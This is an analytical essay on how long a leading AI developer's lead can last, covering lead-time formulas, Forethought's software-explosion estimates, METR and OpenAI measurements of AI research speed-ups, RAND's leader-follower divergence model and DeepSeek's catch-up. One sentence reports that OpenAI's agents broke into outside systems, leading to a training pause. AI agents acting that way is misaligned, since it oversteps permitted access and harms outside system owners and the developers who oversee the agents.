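### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

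A few months later he withdrew the argument after finding that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in calendar time. When everyone discovers ideas ten times faster, rivals need only five weeks to match secret ideas that would otherwise have taken them a year. The leader therefore needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

He illustrated this with two identical cars accelerating up the same ramp onto a motorway, three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. Similarly, if every project hoards all its ideas, the leader's advantage in ideas grows while its lead in time stays the same.

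In practice, a project gets much of what it uses from others. If 90% of the leader's new ideas are public, they help both projects equally, like a wind that supplies 90% of the first car's acceleration and pushes the second car just as hard. The distance between the cars grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks a lot.

He still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive at such speeds, and that leads of this length were common. But he gave up the claim that a project could easily keep such a lead for several years while everything got faster. He thought a company that did about 30% of the important research at the start might still manage it.

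### A formula for a faster leader

The formula for T can be extended to cover this case. The calculation is an illustration and isn't Kokotajlo's.

Suppose costs used to fall g-fold a year for both developers, so the leader was T₀ = ln R / ln g years ahead. AI then speeds up the leader's research, so the leader makes m years of ordinary progress each year. A fraction s of the extra progress, m − 1, reaches the follower through publications, leaks or the leader's products, so the follower makes 1 + s(m − 1) years of ordinary progress each year.

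We can measure the distance between them in years of ordinary progress. It starts at T₀. After t years the leader has added mt and the follower [1 + s(m − 1)]t, so the distance is

T₀ + (1 − s)(m − 1)t

Dividing this by the follower's speed gives the time it needs to reach the leader's current level:

T = [T₀ + (1 − s)(m − 1)t] / [1 + s(m − 1)]

Suppose a leader starts one year ahead and its research then runs four times faster for a year. If none of the speed-up reaches the follower, the distance grows to 1 + 3 = 4 years of ordinary progress. The follower still moves at the ordinary speed, so the lead is four years. If half of the speed-up reaches the follower, the distance grows to 2.5 years of ordinary progress, but the follower moves at 2.5 times the ordinary speed, so the lead is still one year. If all of it reaches the follower, the distance stays at one year of ordinary progress and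 the follower moves at four times the ordinary speed, so the lead shrinks to three months.

The table shows the lead after one year for other speed-ups, again with T₀ = 1 year.

| Speed-up | Nothing shared | Half shared | Nine-tenths shared | Everything shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 2 | 2 years | 1 year | 7 months | 6 months |
| m = 4 | 4 years | 1 year | 4 months | 3 months |
| m = 8 | 8 years | 1 year | 3 months | 6 weeks |
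| m = 32 | 32 years | 1 year | 7 weeks | 11 days |

A larger speed-up lengthens a secretive leader's lead and shortens an open leader's. The lead T exceeds the basic bound T₀ only once t is greater than sT₀ / (1 − s). With T₀ = 1 year, that takes about six weeks if a tenth of the speed-up is shared, one year if half is shared, and nine years if nine-tenths is shared. The size of the speed-up, m, doesn't appear in this condition, so it affects how far the lead is from T₀ but not whether it is longer or shorter. This is why the column for half shared is the same all the way down.

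The basic bound fails only for capabilities the leader develops after the speed-up begins. The follower takes T₀ / [1 + s(m − 1)] years, which is never longer than T₀, to match anything the leader could already do at that point.

The formula also quantifies Kokotajlo's mistake. Suppose a project starts three years of ordinary progress ahead of its rival, does research ten times faster, and wants to extend that lead to 30 years, an increase of 27. If it shares nothing, its lead grows by nine years each year, and it reaches its goal in three years. If nine-tenths of the speed-up reaches its rival, the lead grows by 0.9 years each year, and the project needs 30 years.

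The formula applies the speed-up to the whole fall in costs, but faster research doesn't directly make chips cheaper. Chips account for about 17% of the fall if g = 10 and hardware improves 49% a year, so a fourfold speed-up in software would make costs fall about 3.5 times as fast. The formula also uses the same ordinary rate for the leader and the follower, although catching up is probably faster than advancing the frontier.

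### How the basic bound comes back

A follower can also automate its research, only later. In the example with m = 4 and nothing shared, the follower needs one year to reach the level at which AI began to speed up the leader's work. If its own AI then gives it the same speed-up, it covers the leader's four years of progress in one year. The lead is therefore one year rather than four, as with the two cars. The lead is the same for any speed-up, provided each developer's speed depends only on how good its own AI is.

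A poor follower may not get the same speed-up from equally good AI, because it has to pay to run the AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) put the median researcher's use of coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own, at more than $600 a day in mid-August. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 worth a day. By November the top figure had risen to $23,000, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). If the follower in the example could afford only enough AI to double its speed, it would need two years to cover the leader's four years of progress.

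The bound also applies again if software eventually reaches a limit. The leader gets there first and stops gaining from faster research, while the follower keeps improving until its software is equally good. The leader's remaining advantage is then its money. The formula T = ln R / ln g holds again, but g now comes only from cheaper chips. A follower with a tenth of the money would again be 5.8 years behind, as under complete secrecy, so a limit on software doesn't necessarily help the follower.

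### How large the speed-up could be

The most detailed public estimates of m and the limit come from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The paper simulates a company that has just automated all of its AI research, replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The company's stock of chips stays the same, so all further progress comes from software. The simulation uses wide ranges for three main quantities.

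The estimated initial speed-up in software progress ranges from 2-fold to 32-fold, with a median of 8-fold. Five AI researchers estimated that such AI would speed up AI progress as a whole by an average of 5-fold. That implies about 10-fold for software, since Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software and half to more computation. In a simple economic model, having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by only 2.8, because they get in each other's way and compete for chips. Having them think 30 times faster multiplies it by another 5.5, for a combined speed-up of about 15-fold.

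Progress after this first jump depends on whether better AI finds improvements faster than they get harder to find. Forethought measures this with r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort doubles. Each doubling of software changes the time the next one takes by a factor of

2^(p(1/r − 1))

where p, about 0.3, measures how much extra researchers help when they work at the same time. At the median of r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before. At r = 0.6, each takes about 15% longer. Forethought gives a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first. It also assumes that r falls steadily to zero as software nears its limit, so at the median values progress starts to slow again about a sixth of the way there.

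Training could become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient before reaching the limit, a factor of between a million and ten million billion. Part of this estimate comes from comparing AI with people. If training the first such AI takes 10^28 operations and a human brain performs about 10^24 in a lifetime of learning, AI would have to become about four orders of magnitude more efficient to match a person. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 because people learn slowly, from badly chosen material, and with brains whose size was limited by the skull.

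Combining these ranges gives about a 60% chance that at least three years' worth of AI progress happens within one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years' worth does. Computation normally supplies half of AI progress, so getting three years' worth from software alone requires six years' worth of software progress, which is an average m of 6 in the formula.

Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little faith in the exact numbers. Its estimate of r starts at 1.4, based on research on image recognition, and five rough adjustments raise it to 4 and then lower it to 1.2. Researchers used to get more chips every year, and may have found many of their improvements only because they could try things at a new scale. One adjustment corrects for this, and its size comes from Hernandez and Brown's work on image classifiers. The later finding that most efficiency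 gains since 2012 depended on large training runs suggests that the correction could be too small.

The need for experiments may also slow automated research more than the simulation allows. The simulation assumes that a company can partly make up for a shortage of chips with more thinking, but if an idea can be tested only by a large training run, a thousand times as many researchers will mostly be waiting for the same chips. Forethought also notes that earlier AI may already have found the easiest improvements before full automation, which would make the explosion smaller. But a variant with a gradual build-up didn't lower the estimates. The chance of at least three years' progress in one year barely changed, and the chance of at least ten years' progress rose from under 20% to 32%, presumably because this variant assumes better returns to research and more room for improvement at the start.

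The distance to the limit is the least reliable estimate, because much of it is guesswork about the brain. Erdil and Barnett, whom Forethought cites as sceptics, doubt that such an explosion would continue beyond one order of magnitude of improvement. The size of the lead depends heavily on this distance. Suppose that software normally improves tenfold a year, the leader's research runs four times faster and nothing is shared. The leader reaches a limit one order of magnitude away in three months and adds nine months of ordinary progress to its lead. It reaches a limit six orders away in 18 months and adds 4.5 years. With 16 orders left, it could add 12 years. The 32-year lead in the earlier table is impossible under any of these estimates.

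### What developers have measured so far

AI is already speeding up research, though it hasn't fully automated it. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training computation is not the cause.

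The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative methods and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Outsiders can't properly check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In August, Anthropic had been slightly more cautious, saying in the public version of a document that its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from an indicator in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

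Many people had expected a smaller speed-up. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast only 1.15-fold to 1.3-fold for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR's figure covers all progress, whereas m covers only software. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how to convert one to the other. If software used to supply half of the progress and computation grows as before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If software used to supply two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, she puts the software speed-up at 2-fold to 3-fold.

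Research also depends on chips for experiments, so researchers' labour must speed up by more than software progress does. If chips and labour matter equally, a threefold speed-up in software progress requires a ninefold speed-up in labour. Cotra's best guess is about tenfold, because the easy improvements also run out sooner. She worked backwards from METR's estimate, so her figure can't confirm it. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

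Estimates based on the researchers' work are lower or vaguer. *My picture of the present in AI*, written in early 2026, estimated that research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic had sped up about 1.6-fold. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues from the same figure that coding agents alone have more than doubled what researchers get done, if the code is as good as before. Others at METR disagree.

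OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) shows uneven gains on tasks that researchers gave to agents. In October, agents finished without human help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

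This unevenness limits m. If AI did three-quarters of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would run only four times as fast. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the bottleneck, and says that computation may matter more too. These limits could change quickly, though. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the relevant abilities are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

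Developers can also choose to slow down. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks after its agents broke into outside systems in the summer. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that Anthropic's chief executive called for an industry-wide slowdown in September, while METR was measuring how much his company had sped up.

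With m between 2 and 3 and a lead that starts at one year, a year of faster research would give a lead of two to three years if nothing is shared and four to six months if everything is. Nobody has measured s well enough to choose between these outcomes, but METR's two figures allow a crude guess at it. If Anthropic moves at 1.9 times its old pace and developers in general at 1.4 times, the others get 0.4 / 0.9, or 44%, of the extra speed. But the 1.4 figure includes Anthropic's own models, and the other developers also use their own AI. METR thinks the difference between the two figures might not reflect different speeds at all, for example because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks.

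Leaders are trying to keep s low. Anthropic described its redactions to METR as removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Selling a model raises s, because rivals' engineers can use it to write code. The leader can limit this by reserving its best model for its own researchers at first, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell.

### Time or distance

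A faster leader may have a shorter lead in calendar time but a larger one in progress, so it matters which kind of lead makes an advantage decisive.

The outcome of a direct contest seems to depend on the distance between the two sides' technology, however long that distance took to develop. Kokotajlo guessed that Germany in 1939 could have beaten the combined armies of 1910. Its advantage would have been better weapons, and if progress had been ten times faster, a three-year lead would have produced the same advantage. His original argument relied on this when it scaled 30 years down to between 0.3 and 3 years. After the retraction, a reader asked whether a decisive advantage should depend directly on the lead in ideas, and Kokotajlo thought this might make a better model.

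A lead's length in calendar time matters when the leader needs time to use its advantage. Building factories, installing equipment and winning over officials may not become eight times faster just because research has. If a plan takes six months and works only while rivals lack a particular capability, a three-month lead in that capability is too short, however far ahead the leader is in other ways. Diminishing returns can also turn a large lead in effective compute into a small lead in performance.

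Slow people and institutions can also help the leader. Suppose that secrets take six months to leak however fast research goes, as Kokotajlo's point about spies suggests. When research runs at ordinary speed, a follower with a tenth of the money, at g = 10, is 18 months behind, because secrets take six months to leak and costs take another year to fall far enough. If research runs eight times faster, costs fall far enough in six weeks, but the secrets still take six months. The lead shrinks to seven and a half months, but in that time the leader makes five years of ordinary progress, up from 1.5 years at ordinary speed. A government that fears an attack with far better weapons should worry about the five years of progress, while one that wants to repair its computer systems before a second country can break into them has seven and a half months to do it.

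## When feedback makes a lead grow: RAND's leader and follower model

A leader can also turn its lead into further progress, for example by spending its extra income on chips or by learning from its extra customers. Sytsma (2026) models this feedback in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a paper for RAND, a US research organisation. He compares two economic blocs, which could be single countries, once AI can do any work that people can do. He says the leader has a decisive economic advantage if feedback keeps widening the gap and the follower can't realistically do anything to restore the balance in time to matter.

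### The three gaps

The model tracks three gaps between the blocs. The technology gap, x, compares how much each unit of labour produces, whether a person or an AI does the work. The deployment gap, z, compares how much AI labour each economy uses, and the hardware gap, h, compares each economy's capacity to run that labour. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means parity, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much.

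In a short article also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma argues that efficiency gains like DeepSeek's can close a follower's gap in capability, but not necessarily its gap in deployment, and certainly not its gap in infrastructure.

The technology gap changes each year by

dx/dt = φ + λ_x x + β z

Here φ is a temporary head start, for example from better research organisations. The term λ_x x is the effect of the gap on itself. It is negative if technology spreads to the follower faster than the leader pulls away, and positive if better AI helps the leader build still better AI. The last term, β z, represents learning from use. A bloc that runs more AI gains more experience with it.

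The deployment gap changes by

dz/dt = ξ + ρ x + λ_z z − τ (z − h)⁺

Again, ξ is a temporary head start, here in putting AI to work. The term ρ x reflects businesses' greater use of AI when it is better. The term λ_z z is always negative, since the follower adopts AI too and the leader's market eventually fills up. The final term applies only when the deployment gap is larger than the hardware gap. The leader then lacks the hardware for all the AI it wants to run, and the shortage pulls z back towards h at a speed set by τ. During a shortage, h also replaces z in the technology equation, because a bloc learns only from the AI it runs.

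### Half-lives and catch-up dates

Suppose that the head start is over and that use teaches the leader nothing, so φ and β are zero. The technology equation is then dx/dt = λ_x x, and its solution is

x(t) = x(0) e^(λ_x t)

If λ_x is −0.14, the gap halves every 5 years (ln 2 / 0.14). Because the gap is a logarithm, a leader's technology that starts four times as good as the follower's is twice as good after five years, 1.4 times as good after ten and 1.2 times as good after fifteen. If λ_x is 0.5, the gap doubles every 1.4 years, and a twofold advantage becomes fourfold, 16-fold and then 256-fold with successive doublings.

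A gap that halves at fixed intervals never quite closes, whereas the budget formula T = ln R / ln g gives a definite date for catching up. The two results are compatible because T is a lead in calendar time, the time the follower takes to match a given model of the leader's, while x compares the two blocs on the same day. If x measures effective compute, for example, the ratio R is e^x and the formula becomes T = x / ln g. If the leader starts ten times ahead and the follower improves tenfold a year, the lead is one year at first. With λ_x at −0.14, it shrinks to six months for capabilities the leader reaches after five years, and to three months for those it reaches after ten.

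The follower can also draw level on a definite date if the leader stops. In Gan's model, ideas from the leader close a fixed share of the gap each month, δ, as in Sytsma's equation, and the follower's own research closes a fixed amount on top. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after

ln(1 + u) / δ

months, where u is the ratio of borrowed progress to the follower's own progress at the start. For example, if borrowing closes 10% of the gap a month and at first contributes four times as much as the follower's research, the follower needs ln 5 / 0.1 = 16 months. In Sytsma's equation, the two blocs' own research cancels out once the head start ends. A half-life therefore describes two rivals that are both still working, and a catch-up date describes a leader that has stopped or slowed down.

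### When deployment and learning keep the gap open

Adding deployment can make the gaps grow even if λ_x and λ_z are both negative. To see when this happens, leave out the head starts and the hardware shortage, and suppose that both gaps grow at the same yearly rate r. The two equations become

r x = λ_x x + β z and r z = ρ x + λ_z z

Moving the λ terms to the left and multiplying the equations together gives

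(r − λ_x)(r − λ_z) = βρ

This is a quadratic equation in r. Its two solutions add up to λ_x + λ_z, and their product is λ_x λ_z − βρ. Both gaps shrink away only if both solutions are negative, which requires

λ_x + λ_z < 0 and λ_x λ_z > βρ

If λ_x and λ_z are negative, the first condition always holds, so the second decides the outcome. Better technology leads to more deployment (ρ), which in turn improves the technology (β). The gaps grow if this loop is stronger than the two rates at which the follower catches up. In the table, each gap would halve every 3.5 years by itself (λ_x = λ_z = −0.2).

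| β and ρ (equal) | βρ, compared with λ_x λ_z = 0.04 | Growth rate r | What happens to the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.1 | halve every 7 years |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 | stay the same |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.1 | double every 7 years |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.7 | double every year |

The last row uses the values from Sytsma's "development flywheel" scenario, which assumes a lot of learning. At β = 0.9, a leader that deployed twice as much AI as the follower would improve its relative technology by 87% a year from that experience alone. Sytsma says that β and ρ have no empirical precedent and lets both vary between 0 and 1.

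If λ_x is positive, the second condition always fails, because λ_z is negative and βρ can't be negative. Even a tiny lead then grows without limit. At λ_x = 0.5, a leader whose technology is only 1% better than the follower's would have technology a hundred times as good after about 12 years, even without any help from deployment.

### Reinvesting in hardware

A shortage of hardware slows the loop between deployment and learning, but a rich leader can buy more hardware. Sytsma's third equation is

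dh/dt = ψ + μ y + λ_h h

where ψ is a temporary head start, λ_h is the rate at which the follower catches up in hardware, and y is the income gap. The coefficient μ measures how strongly extra income turns into extra hardware. It ranges from 0.003 to 0.1, which corresponds to spending an additional 0.3% to 10% of national income a year on AI infrastructure. The low end is close to the world's spending on cloud computing in 2025, and the high end resembles a wartime mobilisation.

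How quickly income responds to better technology depends on how quickly investment in ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, adjusts. If it adjusts at once, y is x + z, or x + h during a hardware shortage. If it adjusts slowly, y is initially only 70% of that sum. For example, a leader with a sixfold advantage in technology and deployment combined would have six times the follower's income if investment adjusts at once, and initially 3.5 times if it adjusts slowly.

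With fast investment, the same algebra shows that the gaps grow during a hardware shortage if

βμ > λ_x (λ_h + μ)

The loop now runs from income to hardware to deployment to better technology, and back to income. In the flywheel scenario, with λ_h also at −0.2 and μ at 0.1, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02. The gaps still grow, but they take 4.5 years to double instead of one. They would stop growing if μ fell below about 0.036, or 3.6% of national income.

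Scarce hardware can also keep a lead from growing. In Sytsma's "stable gap" scenario, the feedback loop between deployment and learning is strong enough to widen the gaps when hardware is plentiful. During a shortage the gaps shrink, but they would take about 32 years to halve. Over 20 years, such a slow decline is hard to distinguish from a permanent lead.

### Where the upper value of 0.5 comes from

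Sytsma derives the highest value of λ_x from estimates of how much automated research could speed up software progress. He assumes that this progress normally doubles effective compute every six months, which is a growth rate of ln 2 / 0.5 = 1.4 a year. A fourfold speed-up adds three times that rate. He then assumes that half of software progress matters for the economy's technology and that a quarter of the leader's gain remains after ideas have spread. The result is

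0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 = 0.53

which he rounds down to 0.5. The half has some support, since he cites estimates that algorithms account for 40 to 60% of progress in frontier AI. He gives no separate evidence for the quarter. If half of the gain remained, the result would be about 1.05, and if everything spread to the follower, it would be zero. With the software speed-up of 2-fold to 3-fold that Cotra estimates for 2026, it would be 0.18 to 0.35.

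Sytsma also uses 0.53 as λ_x, which has different units. The equation multiplies λ_x by the gap, but 0.53 is the amount the leader gains each year, so it belongs in the equation as a constant, like φ. The two uses give the same result only when the gap is 1, meaning the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. The table shows the difference for a leader that starts with a gap of 0.25, or technology 28% better.

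| Years | Gap if it grows by 0.5 a year | Gap if λ_x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.75 (16-fold) | 3.0 (21-fold) |
| 10 | 5.25 (190-fold) | 37 (10^16-fold) |
| 20 | 10.25 (28,000-fold) | 5,500 (a number with nearly 2,400 digits) |

The gap passes a hundredfold within nine years in both versions, so the danger that worries Sytsma remains despite this objection. But if the follower improves tenfold a year, the lead time grows by only about 2.6 months each year with the constant gain, while it grows exponentially with λ_x = 0.5.

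The gap may also stop widening even if the leader keeps a constant advantage in speed. In Gan's model, it levels off because the follower borrows more as it falls further behind. The gap settles at the leader's yearly advantage divided by the yearly rate at which borrowing closes it. Without Sytsma's assumption that a quarter remains, for example, the leader gains 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 = 2.1 a year before any ideas spread. At Gan's rate of spreading, about 1.3 a year, the gap settles at 1.6 and the leader stays about five times ahead. At 0.14 a year, it settles at 15 and the leader is three million times ahead. The result therefore depends heavily on how fast technology spreads, and neither rate comes from direct measurements of AI. Gan fitted his to a scenario with an assumed lag and catch-up time, and Sytsma's range for λ_x is based on how quickly ordinary research loses its value, roughly 15%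 a year.

### What the simulations found

Because many inputs are uncertain, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing each value evenly and independently from a range. For λ_x the range was −0.30 to 0.50, and for λ_z it was −0.36 to −0.09, based on how fast people adopted smartphones. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, which then faded, and investment was either fast or slow. Each run covered 20 years.

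He counted a run as convergent if its equations made the gaps shrink over the long term. He also recorded how many runs reached a hundredfold income gap by year 20, which would require the leader's economy to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's.

| Head start | Convergent, fast investment | Convergent, slow investment | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
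|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start made a hundredfold gap more likely but hardly affected the share of convergent runs. This follows from the equations, in which the starting gap affects how large the gaps are at any given time but not whether they eventually grow or shrink.

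In the remaining runs, between 16% and 38% depending on the row, the two economies were growing apart but had not reached a hundredfold gap. After 20 years, the leader's income in these runs was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's, so a run can count as "divergent" even when the difference between the two economies is quite ordinary.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λ_x. In the other 82, the gap was driven by reinvestment in hardware in 80 runs and by the loop between deployment and learning in two. That loop rarely produces so large a gap by itself because growing deployment soon runs short of hardware. Runs with a positive λ_x typically took about 10 years to reach a hundredfold gap, and the others took about 14.5.

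### How much the ranges decide

These percentages depend heavily on the range chosen for λ_x. Every run with a positive λ_x diverges, whether or not hardware is scarce, and 62.5% of the interval from −0.30 to 0.50 lies above zero. The choice of range therefore makes about that share of the runs diverge.

The other ranges determine most of the remaining results. As an illustration, under the condition for plentiful hardware, only about 14% of the negative draws from the same ranges converge, or 5% of all runs. Under the condition for scarce hardware, about half converge, or 20% of all runs. That is close to the 20 to 24% in the simulations, which suggests that scarce hardware prevents divergence in many of the simulated runs.

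We can use the published counts to estimate how the result would change under other beliefs about λ_x. An even draw should give about 2,500 runs with a positive λ_x and 1,500 with a negative one. Roughly 78% of the positive runs and 5% of the negative runs reached a hundredfold gap. If those rates stay the same, the overall share of runs reaching that gap depends on how likely λ_x is to be positive.

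| Probability that λ_x is positive | Share of runs with a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|
| 10% | 13% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 62.5% (RAND's range) | 51% |

Faster spreading of technology would lower the probability in the first column. RAND's lower limit of −0.30 for λ_x means the gap takes at least 2.3 years to halve. In Gan's model, borrowing would halve it in about 6.5 months. If the range for λ_x extended down to Gan's rate, only 28% of values drawn uniformly from it would be positive. The comparison is rough, because Gan models the most advanced AI systems and RAND models the technology of whole economies, which probably spreads more slowly.

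Sytsma defends the simulations as a map of possible regimes, not a set of forecasts. He chose wide ranges to avoid false precision where evidence is missing, and says that neither a decisive advantage nor an intelligence explosion follows from his results. This is a fair defence of the two thresholds for growth, which hold whatever the ranges are, but it works less well for the percentages. He writes that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions" because 40 to 60% of runs reached a hundredfold gap, but nearly all of those runs assume that a lead in technology makes itself larger.

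His robustness checks don't test how the overall results would change if a positive λ_x were less likely. Lowering the income threshold to fiftyfold changed the share of runs that reached it by about one percentage point, as did assuming that capital receives a much smaller share of income. He also varied the main inputs of his example scenarios by 20% in either direction, which almost never changed the type of outcome.

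The findings about policy have a similar weakness. Sytsma tested what a follower could do once the leader had five times its income. The strongest package, which slowed the leader's research and restricted its hardware, prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases with a negative λ_x, but in only 12% of those with a positive one. He concludes that self-reinforcing technology is hard to stop at that stage. But the package lowers λ_x by only 0.06, so it can't make a value of 0.3 negative. A policy that spread the leader's technology much faster could have a larger effect. His finding that weak early action often works better than strong late action is less sensitive to the size of that reduction, because an early policy starts with a smaller gap and has more time to work.

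### When a lead has no finite limit

The follower can still reach a particular capability while the gap grows. Sytsma's equations track only the differences between the blocs, so they don't determine how fast the follower advances. If the follower's technology improves at any steady rate, it eventually reaches every level the leader has reached.

When λ_x is positive, however, no single limit on the lead holds for all capabilities. In the earlier example, the gap starts at tenfold and the follower improves tenfold a year. If λ_x is 0.5, the lead starts at one year, then grows to 12 years for capabilities the leader reaches in year five and 148 years for those it reaches in year ten.

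The follower eventually reaches any given capability unless its own progress stops, or slows so much that its total progress never passes some limit. For example, if it makes one unit of progress this year and its progress halves every year after that, it never makes more than two units in total. A leader three units ahead would then stay ahead even if it made no further progress. The model doesn't show that this happens, since a follower can have a hundredth of the leader's income and still be getting richer.

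Sytsma acknowledges in a footnote that catch-up may intensify as the gap grows, for instance because there is more to copy. He says this would make divergence less common and replace unlimited growth with a very large but finite gap. But the gap needn't be very large. If feedback adds 0.1x a year and catch-up removes 0.05x², they balance at x = 2, where the leader's technology is 7.4 times as good as the follower's. If the gap starts below that level and the follower improves tenfold a year, the lead never exceeds about ten months.

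Physical limits would also end the growth. By Forethought's estimates, AI training could become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient. If x measured only that efficiency and λ_x were 0.5, a tenfold gap would grow to 6 orders of magnitude in 3.6 years and to 16 in 5.5 years. Once the gap reached the limit, the leader could extend its lead only through other advantages such as hardware.

Sytsma lists other simplifications. The model has no alliances or third countries, and the blocs don't trade AI services, although a follower that could buy the leader's AI might gain much of its benefit without matching its technology. The model also assumes that AI replaces human labour perfectly. He shows that if it doesn't, differences in deployment affect income less while people still do much of the work, but their effect grows as AI takes over more of it. Finally, the model assumes that AI remains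 under human control.

Sytsma's later work on the spread of dangerous AI, *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026), starts from falling costs instead, and concludes that export controls and restrictions on cloud computing therefore provide safety for only a limited time. Both arguments can be right about the same two countries, because the leader's lead in income could keep growing while the follower acquires, a few years late, every model that could help it design a weapon.

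## What observed lags say about the models

So far, followers have matched the leading AI models within months, not years. To compare these lags with the models, we can turn the formula for T round. If T = ln R / ln(gf), then

gf = R^(1/T)

with T in years. This is the combined rate at which costs would have to fall and the follower's budget would have to grow for money alone to explain the lag.

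| Observed lag | R = 2 | R = 3 | R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 6 months | 4 | 9 | 100 |
| 4 months | 8 | 27 | 1,000 |
| 3 months | 16 | 81 | 10,000 |
| 2 months | 64 | 729 | 1,000,000 |

Small errors in a short lag change the implied rate greatly, because the lag is in the exponent. At R = 10, shortening the lag from 12 months to 11 raises the implied rate from 10 to 12, while shortening it from 3 months to 2 raises the rate from 10,000 to a million.

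The basic bound is a maximum lag of 6 to 10 months for R = 10 at catch-up rates of 57-fold to 10-fold a year, so a shorter lag is consistent with it. But if a follower needs only three months, either it had help that the formula leaves out or one of the inputs is wrong.

R should be calculated from what the follower could afford when the leader succeeded, but outsiders more often know what the follower eventually paid for its matching model. That amount already includes any growth in the follower's budget, so using it in the formula gives g alone.

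### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, a month later. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training V3 took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, which would cost $5.576 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Josephson compares this with the 30.84 million hours, on more powerful chips, that Meta needed for Llama 3.1-405B, released five months before V3. That is an 11-fold reduction in training hours in five months, a rate of about 300-fold a year. But Llama 3.1-405B is one of the two models behind Shah's objection about wasteful leaders, and Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* also said that V3's numbers made Meta look wasteful.

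Comparing V3 with a more efficient leader gives much lower rates. Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that V3 came close to American models 7 to 10 months older. Sonnet's exact cost is secret, so the table uses three possible values.

| Assumed cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | R | Implied g, 10-month lag | Implied g, 7-month lag |
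|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 3.6 | 5 | 9 |
| $30 million | 5.4 | 8 | 18 |
| $50 million | 9.0 | 14 | 43 |

All of these rates are within the range that researchers have measured by other methods. Amodei also thought V3 was on trend. If costs fall fourfold a year, a model as good as the American ones should by then have cost a third to a quarter as much. He judged V3 to be worse than those models by about a factor of two in computation, so it could have cost an eighth as much without beating the trend. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for export controls, but his estimate of the lag has some independent support. SemiAnalysis found that V3 roughly matched GPT-4o, which was seven months older.

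R1 looks far more impressive. Raschka puts it 130 days behind the closed frontier at its release. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1. A tenfold saving in 130 days implies that the compute needed falls about 640-fold a year.

That rate probably reflects an unusual moment. Training models to reason was new, and Amodei explains that developers were still spending so little on it that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Any company with a strong ordinary model could therefore afford to make a reasoning model. DeepSeek later disclosed that turning V3 into R1 had cost $294,000, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Epoch AI mentions a rumour that Anthropic reproduced o1's method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it.

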